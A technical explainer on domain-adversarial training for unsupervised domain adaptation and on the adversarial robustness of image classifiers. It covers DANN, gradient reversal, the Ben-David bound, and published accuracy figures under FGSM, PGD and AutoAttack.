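# Domain-Adversarial Training and the Adversarial Robustness of Classifiers

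## Two kinds of adversary: domain shift and input perturbations

Domain-adversarial training teaches a classifier to work on unlabelled data. The classifier learns from labelled data of a related kind. A second network, the domain discriminator, learns to predict from the classifier's internal features which kind of data an example came from, and training adjusts those features to make the prediction fail. Adversarial robustness is a separate property, which a classifier has if its answers stay correct when someone makes small changes to the input, chosen to cause a mistake. The two research fields share the word "adversarial" and a good deal of mathematics, but the adversary in domain-adversarial training is the discriminator, while in robustness research it is whoever changes the input.

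### Domain shift

A typical image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, a deep neural network, turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The label head, often a single layer, turns the features into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

A classifier may perform poorly when the images it is used on differ from those it was trained on. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) had synthetic training images particularly in mind. Rendering software can produce these in any quantity and label them automatically, because the object being rendered is already known, whereas a person has to label photographs. The VisDA benchmark combines labelled synthetic images with photographs. According to *VisDA* (2017), the paper that introduced it, the labelled part consists of 152,397 images rendered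 from 1,907 three-dimensional models, and the other part consists of photographs of the same twelve kinds of object. The renderings are the source domain, the distribution that supplies labelled training data, and the photographs are the target domain, the distribution on which the classifier will have to work.

Ignoring the difference greatly reduces accuracy. In *Generate To Adapt* (2017), a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image network) trained on the renderings alone classified 40.2% of VisDA's validation photographs correctly. The same network reached 69.5% when training also used the photographs, without their labels.

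Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) formally define unsupervised domain adaptation in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. The learner receives labelled examples from the source domain and unlabelled examples from the target domain, and has to find a classifier with a low probability of error on the target. "Unsupervised" refers only to the target data. This problem differs from an attack in that nobody chose the gap between the domains to harm the classifier, and the unlabelled target examples give the learner a fair sample of what it will meet later.

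### Input perturbations

To say that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model: a statement of which changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. The most common threat model for images is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. It contains every image x′ in which no single value differs from the original x by more than ε:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

A digital photograph usually stores red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and software divides them by 255 before they enter the network. With ε = 2/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 118 to 122, and with ε = 8/255, anything from 112 to 128. The maximum shifts are about 0.8% and 3.1% of the full range. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker can alter all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image at once. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that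 attacks also clip the result to the valid range, which here is 0 to 255.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why such small shifts matter using only a linear model. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the score by εmn. For the image above and ε = 2/255, this is about 1,180 times m. If the signs of the shifts are random instead, the shifts mostly cancel, and the typical change (for weights of equal magnitude) is only about 3 times m. Neural networks are not linear, but they argued that these networks behave linearly enough for small shifts to add up in the same way.

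Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), puts the network's gradient in the place of the weights. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss of a classifier with parameters θ on an image x with correct label y, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. FGSM takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

This needs one gradient computation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) warns that FGSM's design aims at speed, and that several smaller steps do better. The usual multi-step version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test:

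xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range. The search often starts from a random point inside the ball. *DART* (Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2024), a study of robustness in domain adaptation, used ε = 2/255 in its main experiments, with five steps of 1/255 during training and twenty steps in evaluation, and repeated the tests at ε = 8/255.

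Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a named attack with a stated ε. The attack has to be named because it can miss harmful perturbations that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure.

How far PGD overstates robust accuracy depends on the model. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This was nearly right for their own classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) lowered its robust accuracy only from 47.04% to 44.04%. PGD overstated the robustness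 of other defences much more. When a classifier gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the loss gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. One CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30% still scored 79.67% against an improved PGD that used the ordinary loss, but only 40.22% against Croce and Hein's full set of attacks.

That set is AutoAttack. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that does not change when the classifier's scores are rescaled by a common factor. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes random changes, keeping those that help. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, so AutoAttack is stricter than PGD alone. For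 48 of 49 published defences, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test.

Adversarial perturbations also differ from common image corruptions such as noise, blur and digital defects. Gao, Huang and colleagues study these corruptions in *Towards Better Robustness against Common Corruptions for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, using a standard test set of 15 corruption types at five severities. Blur may change an image far more visibly than an ε of 8/255 allows, but it does not depend on the classifier's weights. Resistance to common corruptions therefore gives little assurance of resistance to adversarial perturbations, or the reverse. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier on images with random noise of size ε, and it still misclassified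 86.2% of FGSM images with the same ε. Training on FGSM images reduced the error to 17.9%.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training is training on perturbations found during training. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ that raises the loss most for each image. The outer part is the training, which adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. In practice, PGD perturbs each batch, and an ordinary training step then uses the perturbed images instead of the originals. PGD computes the next batch's perturbations against the updated network. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) report in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that this typically takes more than ten times as much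 computation as normal training.

The standard defence uses the correct label y in both the inner and the outer problem. In unsupervised domain adaptation the target images have no labels, so this defence cannot be applied to the domain where the classifier needs protection.

The method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, TRADES, gets around part of this difficulty. They start from a simple piece of bookkeeping. An image on which a classifier fails under attack is either one it already gets wrong, or one it gets right but which lies within ε of the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Hence

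robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The training loss has a term for each:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)).

The clean term compares the prediction f(x) with the true label. The consistency term penalises any difference between the predictions on the original image and on a perturbed copy x′. *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (Levi, Attias and Kontorovich, 2021) describes the comparison in TRADES as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms. On CIFAR-10, with ε just under 8/255, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.53% to 50.64% but reduced clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%.

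Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a line cut into stripes of width ε, whose labels alternate. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring stripe. If a classifier gives the same answer everywhere, perturbations never change its predictions, but they are no better than chance, so its clean and robust errors are both 50%.

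The consistency term contains no label, so it can be computed on unlabelled target images. But as the stripes example shows, consistency keeps a prediction stable whether or not it is right, and on a shifted domain many predictions are already wrong.

### The two opponents

In domain-adversarial training, the adversary is a trained network called the domain discriminator. It receives features from both domains and adjusts its weights to predict the domain correctly. The feature extractor adjusts its weights in the opposite direction to make that prediction fail, and neither network changes the images. The feature extractor and the label head also lower the classification loss on source images. Gradient reversal lets all of this happen in one training run.

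In adversarial training, the adversary is a search procedure with no weights of its own. It perturbs one image at a time, and each search starts from scratch.

| | Domain discriminator | Search over inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | Features of source and target examples | An image, its label and, usually, the classifier's gradients |
| Controls | Its own weights | The perturbation δ, within ε |
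| Goal | Minimise the error in predicting the domain | Maximise the classification loss |
| Opposed by | The feature extractor, which maximises the discriminator's error | The feature extractor and label head, which minimise the classification loss |
| Active | In training only | In adversarial training, and again in use if someone attacks |

The last row matters most in practice. Ganin and colleagues use the discriminator only in training, but keep the label head at test time. An attacker at test time faces an extractor and label head with fixed weights, and knows those weights under the usual "white-box" threat model. The attacker can then compute perturbations that played no part in the adversarial training of the features.

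### Benchmarks

Most experiments that study domain shift and input perturbations together use the same few image collections. Each collection shows its classes in several visual styles, so any style can serve as the source domain and another as the target.

- **Digits** is a group of five collections of the numerals 0 to 9, among them handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS) and photographed house numbers (SVHN).
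- **Office-31** has 4,110 images of 31 kinds of office object, from Amazon product pages, a webcam and a better camera.
- **Office-Home**, which *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) introduced because Office-31 was too small for deep learning, has about 15,500 images of 65 everyday objects as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.
- **PACS** covers seven classes as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.
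- **VisDA** pairs its renderings with photographs in twelve classes; the usual target set, by the count in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Based on the Predictive Uncertainty of Models* (2022), holds 55,388 of them.
- **DomainNet** is the largest, with roughly 600,000 images in 345 classes and six styles, from photographs to quick line drawings.

Researchers write a task with an arrow from source to target, so Photo→Sketch means that the source data are labelled photographs and the target data are unlabelled sketches. Wang and colleagues ran experiments on all 46 ordered pairs of domains within each of Digits, Office-Home, PACS and VisDA.

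## How a domain discriminator aligns features

The original form of domain-adversarial training is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced it for image classifiers, and Ganin and colleagues later applied it to product reviews and to recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras. DANN adds one component, the domain discriminator, to a standard classifier. In most of the image experiments, the discriminator was a small network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which Ganin and colleagues admit was an arbitrary choice.

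### The objective

Each training batch holds 64 source images and 64 target images. The feature extractor processes all 128 images, and the discriminator receives all their features. The label head trains only on the source features.

Let φ stand for the parameters of the extractor, κ for those of the label head and ψ for those of the discriminator. The classification loss C(φ, κ) is the average loss of the label head on the source images. The domain loss D(φ, ψ) depends on p(x), the probability of "target" that the discriminator assigns to an image x:

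D = −(average over source images of log(1 − p(x))) − (average over target images of log p(x)).

With natural logarithms, D is 0 for a discriminator that is always certain and always right, and 2 log 2 ≈ 1.386 for one that answers ½ every time. DANN combines the two losses in one expression:

E(φ, κ, ψ) = C(φ, κ) − λ · D(φ, ψ).

The goal of training is to minimise E over φ and κ while maximising it over ψ. Because D has a minus sign in front of it, maximising E over ψ makes D small, which improves the discriminator. Minimising E over φ makes C small and D large, which produces features that still separate the classes but no longer separate the domains. The weight λ sets how much alignment counts relative to classification.

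With a learning rate μ, gradient steps towards this solution are

φ ← φ − μ (∂C/∂φ − λ ∂D/∂φ)

κ ← κ − μ ∂C/∂κ

ψ ← ψ − μ ∂D/∂ψ.

If the minus sign in front of λ in the extractor's update were a plus sign, the update would lower the domain loss and drive the features of the two domains apart.

### Gradient reversal

Standard software computes the gradient of one loss and updates every parameter to reduce it. DANN must update ψ to reduce D and φ to increase it. Ganin and Lempitsky achieved this with a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator. On the forward pass, the layer passes the features to the discriminator unchanged. On the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by −λ. No mathematical function has both properties, but software lets a programmer define the two passes separately.

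The chain rule explains why this is enough. Backpropagation starts at the loss and works back towards the image. It reaches the discriminator first and computes ∂D/∂ψ there, before the reversal layer has changed anything. It then computes ∂D/∂z, the effect of the features z on the domain loss. Without a reversal layer, the extractor's gradient would be

∂D/∂φ = ∂D/∂z · ∂z/∂φ.

The layer replaces ∂D/∂z with −λ ∂D/∂z, so the product becomes −λ ∂D/∂φ. The branch to the label head has no such layer, so it contributes ∂C/∂φ unchanged. Ordinary gradient descent on C + D therefore does all three updates in one backward pass.

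A model with one number per image shows the effect. Let the extractor multiply its input by a single weight, f = wx, with w = 1. A source example x = 1 and a target example x = 3 have features 1 and 3, a gap of 2. Let the discriminator's probability of "target" be σ(f − 2), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. The discriminator gives 0.269 for the source example and 0.731 for the target example, so both probabilities are on the correct side of 0.5, and D is 0.627.

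The derivative of D with respect to a feature is p for a source example and p − 1 for a target example. Multiplying by x gives the gradient in w:

- source: 0.269 × 1 = 0.269
- target: (0.731 − 1) × 3 = −0.807
- sum: −0.538

Without reversal, a gradient descent step of size 0.1 would raise w to 1.054 and push the features further apart. Reversal with λ = 1 changes the gradient to +0.538, so the same step lowers w to 0.946. The features become 0.946 and 2.839, and the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.892. With the discriminator unchanged, the domain loss rises from 0.627 to 0.658.

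The discriminator also takes a step in the same pass. Write it as σ(vf − 2), with v = 1. The gradient in v is also −0.538, since v and w affect the discriminator's output only through their product. This gradient is not reversed, so v rises to 1.054. The product vw is now 0.997, and D is 0.628, almost its starting value. The features can therefore keep changing while the domain loss stays steady. Shrinking the features does not make the domains indistinguishable, because a larger v can make up for any smaller w except zero. At w = 0 the two features are identical, but they carry no information about the input. In a full network, the classification loss works against this outcome.

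Ganin and Lempitsky increased λ gradually, because the discriminator's gradient is mostly noise before it has learned anything. If t is the fraction of training completed, their schedule is

λ(t) = 2 / (1 + e⁻¹⁰ᵗ) − 1.

This schedule gives a weight of 0 at the start of training, 0.46 after a tenth of it and 0.99 at the halfway point. Ganin and colleagues did not tune the schedule, and they applied it only to the extractor. They trained the discriminator at full weight throughout so that it would learn as fast as the label head.

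Reversal gives the extractor almost no signal when the domains are easy to tell apart, even though the features are then far from aligned. For a target example with p close to 1, the derivative p − 1 is close to 0, and reversing its sign doesn't change its size. Swapping the domain labels avoids this. The extractor then minimises the loss that the discriminator would have if every target example were labelled as source, so the derivative becomes p, which is close to 1. Ganin and Lempitsky tried this version and saw no significant improvement, but one of DANN's successors uses it.

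### The Ben-David bound

The main theoretical reason to expect lower target error from indistinguishable features is a bound for two-class problems. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every classifier h in a class H satisfies

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + J.

Here err_S(h) and err_T(h) are the probabilities that h errs on a source example and on a target example. J is the ideal joint loss, the lowest value of err_S + err_T that any single classifier in H can reach. The remaining term is half the HΔH-divergence, which compares how often two classifiers disagree in each domain:

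d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · sup over h, h′ in H of | P_S[h ≠ h′] − P_T[h ≠ h′] |.

"Sup" means the largest value over all pairs of classifiers in H. The divergence ranges from 0 to 2, and it is large if some pair agrees on nearly all source examples but disagrees on many target examples. One cannot tell from source labels which of those two classifiers is better on the target.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that reaches the ideal joint loss. If h errs on a target example, then either h* errs on it too or h and h* disagree, so

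err_T(h) ≤ err_T(h*) + P_T[h ≠ h*].

By the definition of the divergence, P_T[h ≠ h*] is at most P_S[h ≠ h*] + ½ d_HΔH. If h and h* disagree on a source example, at least one of them is wrong, so P_S[h ≠ h*] ≤ err_S(h) + err_S(h*). Adding the three inequalities gives the bound, where J = err_S(h*) + err_T(h*). The full theorem also has a term for estimating the divergence from a finite sample, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows. Wang and colleagues have since extended the bound to perturbed inputs.

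Source labels are enough to measure the source error, and a domain discriminator can estimate the divergence without any labels. Suppose it calls a fraction a of the source examples "target" and a fraction b of the target examples "source". With equal numbers from each domain, its error rate is e = (a + b)/2. The probability that it answers "target" differs between the domains by (1 − b) − a = 1 − 2e, and doubling this gives the estimate

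d ≈ 2(1 − 2e).

The estimate is 0 for a discriminator at chance (e = ½), 1.6 for one that errs on 10% of examples, and 2 for a perfect one. The discriminator maximises the estimate by lowering its error, while the extractor minimises it by raising that error.

Ganin and Lempitsky connect this number to the HΔH-divergence. Whether two label heads h and h′ disagree is a yes-or-no function of the features. If the discriminator's class contains every such function, the best discriminator separates the domains at least as well as any pair of label heads can, so its estimate is an upper bound on d_HΔH. They sketch a discriminator that would satisfy this condition, made of two copies of the label head followed by layers that can learn to detect disagreement.

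A discriminator in training is usually not the best one in its class. Ben-David and colleagues point out that finding the classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable for most classes, so in practice people minimise a smoother loss. If the discriminator has not learned enough, the estimated distance between the domains is too low.

The bound is also loose, so it gives a reason to reduce the divergence but predicts target accuracy poorly. If the source error is 5%, the ideal joint loss is 3% and the discriminator errs on 40% of examples, which is not far from chance, the divergence estimate is 0.4. Adding half of that estimate to the other two terms gives a bound of 28% on the target error.

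Experiments on real data only partly support the link between divergence and accuracy. On Amazon product reviews, Ganin and colleagues found that DANN lowered the divergence estimate compared with both the raw data and an ordinary network. They also tested an older method that learns features by reconstructing reviews from corrupted copies. Its features improved adaptation accuracy but made the domains easier to tell apart than the raw data did, so good transfer does not require low divergence.

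### CDAN, ADDA and MDD

Later methods still train the extractor against an adversary but change one part of the setup. The conditional domain-adversarial network, CDAN, changes the discriminator's input. DANN's discriminator receives only the features and compares the domains as wholes. *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019), a survey, reports the objection that a single discriminator of this kind does not exploit the multimodal structure of the data, meaning the separate clusters that examples form, often one per class.

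*Discriminator-Free Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Robust Speech Classification* (Kaloga and Kodrasi, 2026) describes CDAN as conditioning the discriminator on the label head's predictions. One way to do this is to multiply every feature by every class probability. If the label head gives an image a probability close to 1 of being a car, only the products for "car" are far from zero, and the discriminator in effect compares source cars with target cars. The weakness is that the class of a target image is the model's own prediction, so if the label head misclassifies a target truck as a car, the truck's features will move towards those of the source cars.

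*Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen, 2026) describes adversarial discriminative domain adaptation (ADDA), which uses two extractors. The first trains with a label head on labelled source data, and its weights are then fixed. The second, used only for target data, trains against a discriminator with the swapped-label loss instead of gradient reversal, until its features resemble the source features. The final classifier combines the target extractor with the original label head. Alignment cannot damage performance on the source because the source extractor and label head do not change. But no classification loss constrains the target extractor, so it has more freedom to match a target class with the wrong source class.

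MDD, the margin disparity discrepancy, changes the divergence. Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, list it among the improved measures of the gap between domains, and their own analysis uses a related measure in which a second label classifier takes the discriminator's place. The proof of the Ben-David bound shows why this works. The HΔH-divergence searches over all pairs of classifiers, but the proof uses only pairs that include h, the classifier whose error is in question. It is therefore enough to keep h fixed and search for one opponent:

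sup over h′ in H of ( P_T[h ≠ h′] − P_S[h ≠ h′] ).

This quantity is never larger than ½ d_HΔH and can replace it in the bound. In training, an auxiliary label head h′ learns to agree with h on source features and disagree with it on target features, while the extractor, through gradient reversal, learns to reduce the difference between target and source disagreement. "Margin" means that the method measures disagreement by how far one class's score exceeds the others, rather than only by whether the predicted labels differ.

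### Gains, instability and negative transfer

Ganin and colleagues compared DANN with two versions of the same network, one trained only on source data and one trained with the target labels. MNIST-M, one of the targets, consists of MNIST digits blended with patches of colour photographs, and GTSRB contains traffic signs in 43 classes. Target accuracies were as follows:

| Task | Source only | DANN | With target labels |
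|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST→MNIST-M | 52.25% | 76.66% | 95.96% |
| Synthetic numbers→SVHN | 86.74% | 91.09% | 92.20% |
| SVHN→MNIST | 54.90% | 73.85% | 99.42% |
| Synthetic signs→GTSRB | 79.00% | 88.65% | 99.80% |

On the hardest Office-31 task tested, from Amazon product pages to webcam pictures, DANN raised accuracy from 64.2% to 73.0%, then the best published result. The gains were uneven across tasks. From MNIST to SVHN, the reverse of a task in the table, DANN did not improve on the roughly 25% accuracy that the network reached without adaptation. It beat an ordinary network on nine of the twelve product-review tasks, but the average gain over all twelve was only 0.2 percentage points. With features from the older reconstruction method as input, the average gain was about one point.

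Adaptation can also make a model worse, which is called negative transfer. Kaloga and Kodrasi measured this in speech emotion recognition, where a model labels recordings as angry, happy, sad and so on. They scored each model by the share of recordings it labelled correctly, averaged over the emotions. Across six transfers between English collections, DANN lowered the score by 0.1 points and CDAN raised it by 2.1. Across twelve transfers between languages, DANN lowered it by 8.2 points and CDAN by 0.2. DANN made the model worse in ten of these twelve transfers. In the transfer from a French collection to a German one, DANN lowered the score from 51.3% to 25.7%.

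Two features of this study limit how far it applies to images. The speech encoder was fixed, so only a small network on top of it could adapt, whereas DANN usually adjusts the whole extractor. Kaloga and Kodrasi also made the comparison to introduce a rival method, which uses the label head as the discriminator and gained 7.3 and 5.0 points in the two settings. The test was more realistic than many, though, because they made all tuning choices using only source labels, as anyone without target labels must.

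Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, found large differences between DANN runs. On a hard benchmark of synthetic dog pictures whose backgrounds change between training and testing, DANN averaged 76.75% with a spread of 4.8 points, while ordinary training averaged 77.37% with a spread of 2.4. For the worst-recognised group of images, DANN's spread was 9.3 points. On an easier version of the benchmark, DANN was three points better than ordinary training. The task was domain generalisation, in which the learner has several training domains but no target data, so the results are better evidence about DANN's stability than about its value for adaptation.

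Part of the instability comes from the min-max form. Gradient updates stop at a saddle point, but they may not reach one. In the simplest case, where x minimises xy and y maximises it, simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from the solution at (0, 0). Rangwani and colleagues also linked stability to the classification loss. Training was more stable and target accuracy was higher when that loss was flat around the final weights, whereas smoothing the discriminator's loss lowered accuracy.

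Some recent results are positive. Lalor and colleagues trained models on simulated gamma-ray spectra to identify radioactive isotopes in real measurements. Of the seven adaptation methods they compared, the most consistent improvements came from domain-adversarial training and a method that directly reduces a statistical distance between the features of simulated and real spectra. The latter raised accuracy on one experimental test set from 75.4% to 90.4%. They caution that alignment without labels typically works only if each class produces similar data in both domains.

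### Why alignment does not guarantee accuracy

Someone training a DANN without target labels can still check the source error and the discriminator's error. Ganin and Lempitsky suggest monitoring both, because adaptation in their experiments was more successful when the source error was low and the discriminator's error was high. However, both errors can be ideal even if the classifier gets every target example wrong.

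*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs such a case on the number line. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. All other inputs belong to class 0. A classifier that assigns class 1 only to inputs between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes in either domain, so the ideal joint loss is 0.

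Now suppose that the extractor adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs. Both domains then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and no discriminator can do better than chance. But class 1 occupies the right half of the interval in the source and the left half in the target, so the extractor has aligned each class with the opposite one. At any point, a classifier's answer is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Its two error rates therefore always add up to 100%, and training it to zero source error raises its target error to 100%.

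This does not contradict the Ben-David bound, because the ideal joint loss has risen from 0 to 1. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, prove that the risk is general. Fixing an extractor shrinks the set of available classifiers, because the label head can only use what the features preserve. A smaller set cannot raise the divergence or lower the ideal joint loss. DANN reduces the source error and the divergence, but nothing in its objective keeps the ideal joint loss low, and measuring that loss requires target labels.

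Crosswise matching can happen even when the extractor has a better option, as Johansson and colleagues show with a square divided into four quadrants. Source examples fill the upper left and lower right quadrants, and target examples fill the other two. The class is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. The extractor may keep either the vertical or the horizontal coordinate. Either choice aligns the domains perfectly, since both coordinates cover the same range evenly in both domains, and either allows zero source error. A classifier that uses the vertical coordinate is also right on every target example, but one that uses the horizontal coordinate learns from the source that "left" means class 1 and is wrong on every target example. Both solutions fit the source data and the unlabelled target data equally well, so no algorithm could choose between them without a further assumption.

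Reverse validation, the usual check, can also miss swapped classes. Ganin and colleagues used it to choose λ and other settings. They trained a classifier, used its predictions on the target examples as pseudo-labels, and trained a second classifier in the opposite direction, from the pseudo-labelled target data to the source. They then tested the second classifier on the source labels. If both runs match the classes crosswise, the two swaps cancel out, and the second classifier labels the source perfectly even though the first mislabels the target.

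These examples prove that total failure is possible, but not that it is common. Photographs of cars usually resemble drawings of cars more than drawings of horses, so training can more easily reach the correct matching from the network's initial weights. The argument from class frequencies is stronger because it applies to every possible matching.

When the classes occur in different proportions in the two domains, perfect alignment forces a classifier that is always right on the source to make errors on the target. Suppose half of the source images show dogs and half show cats, but only 10% of the target images show dogs. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, so do the label head's predictions. Such a classifier predicts "dog" for half of the source images, so it also predicts "dog" for half of the target images. It is therefore wrong on at least 40% of the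 target images.

Zhao and colleagues prove a version for two classes that also covers partial alignment. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 for identical ones to 1 for ones that do not overlap. DANN's own loss is closely related: with the best possible discriminator, D equals 2 log 2 · (1 − JS), where JS is this divergence between source and target features. Let d_Y be the square root of the divergence between the class frequencies of the two domains, and d_Z the square root of the divergence between their features. If d_Y is at least as large as d_Z, then

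err_S(h) + err_T(h) ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)².

For the cats and dogs with perfect alignment, the right-hand side is 7.3%. This is much weaker than the 40% that follows from counting answers, and Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not the tightest possible. The bound is 0 in their crosswise example, because the classes are equally frequent in both domains. But the formula implies that a classifier can be free of error in both domains only if d_Z is at least d_Y. So when class frequencies differ, an error-free classifier needs features that also differ between the domains. Separate extractors for source and target, as in ADDA, do not remove this limit.

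*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from the same bound that methods of this kind are "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ. This conclusion goes further than the bound, which sets a minimum error but does not show that alignment is worse than no adaptation. Digit frequencies differ between SVHN and MNIST, yet DANN gained 19 points there.

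Zhao and colleagues also looked for the effect in practice by training DANN on four tasks among MNIST, USPS and SVHN and tracking its accuracy. Target accuracy rose steeply in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, since continued training aligns the features more closely, but overfitting to the source could produce a similar curve. Ganin and colleagues had seen a slight decline like this on Office-31, and it became much stronger when they switched the discriminator off.

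## What small input perturbations do to aligned features

A DANN can adapt well to its target domain and still fail on nearly every target image after a change too small to notice. Wang and colleagues trained DANN without any defence on their 46 pairs of domains and attacked the target test images with ε = 2/255. Average accuracy over the pairs in each benchmark was as follows:

| Benchmark | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
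|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 69.9% | 53.9% | 53.4% |
| Office-Home | 57.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| PACS | 81.1% | 11.0% | 3.6% |
| VisDA | 73.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

AutoAttack pushed DANN's accuracy below random guessing on all three datasets. Guessing would score about 1.5% on Office-Home's 65 classes, 14% on PACS and 8% on VisDA. Accuracy can fall below chance because an attack steers each image towards a wrong answer, whereas noise that only hid the object would leave a classifier guessing.

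The digits look like an exception, and several differences could explain it. Wang and colleagues used small convolutional networks for the digits and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for the other benchmarks. An MNIST digit also has only 784 input values, far fewer than a colour photograph, so an attacker can combine fewer small changes.

The size of ε also matters. Zhang, Chao and Yan (2020), in *Robustified Domain Adaptation*, attacked digit classifiers with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and USPS and ε = 0.031 on MNIST-M, about 38 times and 4 times the limit that Wang and colleagues used. One classifier used ADDA, and the other used SRDC, which clusters target features and has no domain discriminator. Their clean accuracies ranged from 78.0% to 96.0%, and both classifiers fell to 0.0% on all three tasks. A shift of 0.3 is easy to see, but 0.031 is just under 8/255. The digit networks in the table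 may therefore just fail at a somewhat larger ε than the others.

### Weak and strong attacks

A single-step attack makes an undefended model look much more robust than it is. In *Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lo and Patel, 2022), a DANN with a clean accuracy of 73.2% on VisDA kept 21.2% under FGSM but 0% under 20-step PGD. In *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), an MDD model's accuracy on the same benchmark fell from 72.20% to 41.15% under FGSM, and to 11.82%, 4.03% and 3.06% under PGD with 10, 20 and 100 steps. Both studies give ε as 3, presumably meaning 3/255.

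These attacks use the true labels of the target images. The learner never had those labels, but an attacker can often get them by looking at the images.

*Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports milder damage on Office-31. The accuracy of its CDAN model fell from 88.2% to 34.7% under an iterative version of FGSM and to 35.7% under PGD. The perturbation limit was ε = 0.1, about 25/255 if pixel values are on the usual scale from 0 to 1. This is hard to reconcile with the result of Zhang, Chao and Yan, whose ADDA model kept at most 0.2% accuracy on any Office-31 task at ε = 0.031.

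The step size is a likely reason. Huang and colleagues moved each value by 0.05 at a time, half the limit, so the search could try only five shifts per value: −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.1. AutoAttack, parts of which adjust their own step size, lowered the same CDAN model's accuracy to 12.5%.

### Alignment without a discriminator

A DANN may have low robust accuracy for reasons other than its discriminator. One check is to align the domains without a discriminator, by training the network to reduce a measure of the difference between their features. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart the domains' average features are after a mapping that makes many kinds of difference show up in the averages. Correlation alignment (CORAL) compares how the features vary together in each domain.

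Wang and colleagues tried all three methods on one PACS task, Photo→Sketch, without any defence:

| Alignment method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 74.0% | 24.0% | 5.6% |
| MMD | 68.7% | 23.4% | 11.0% |
| CORAL | 68.2% | 3.6% | 0.2% |

Removing the discriminator did not make the model robust to small perturbations. CORAL was the most fragile of the three methods, while DANN and MMD had about the same accuracy under PGD. Under AutoAttack, MMD was about twice as accurate as DANN. The 5.4-point gap is larger than would be expected by chance, given standard errors of 1.3 and 1.4 points, but it comes from three repetitions of one task.

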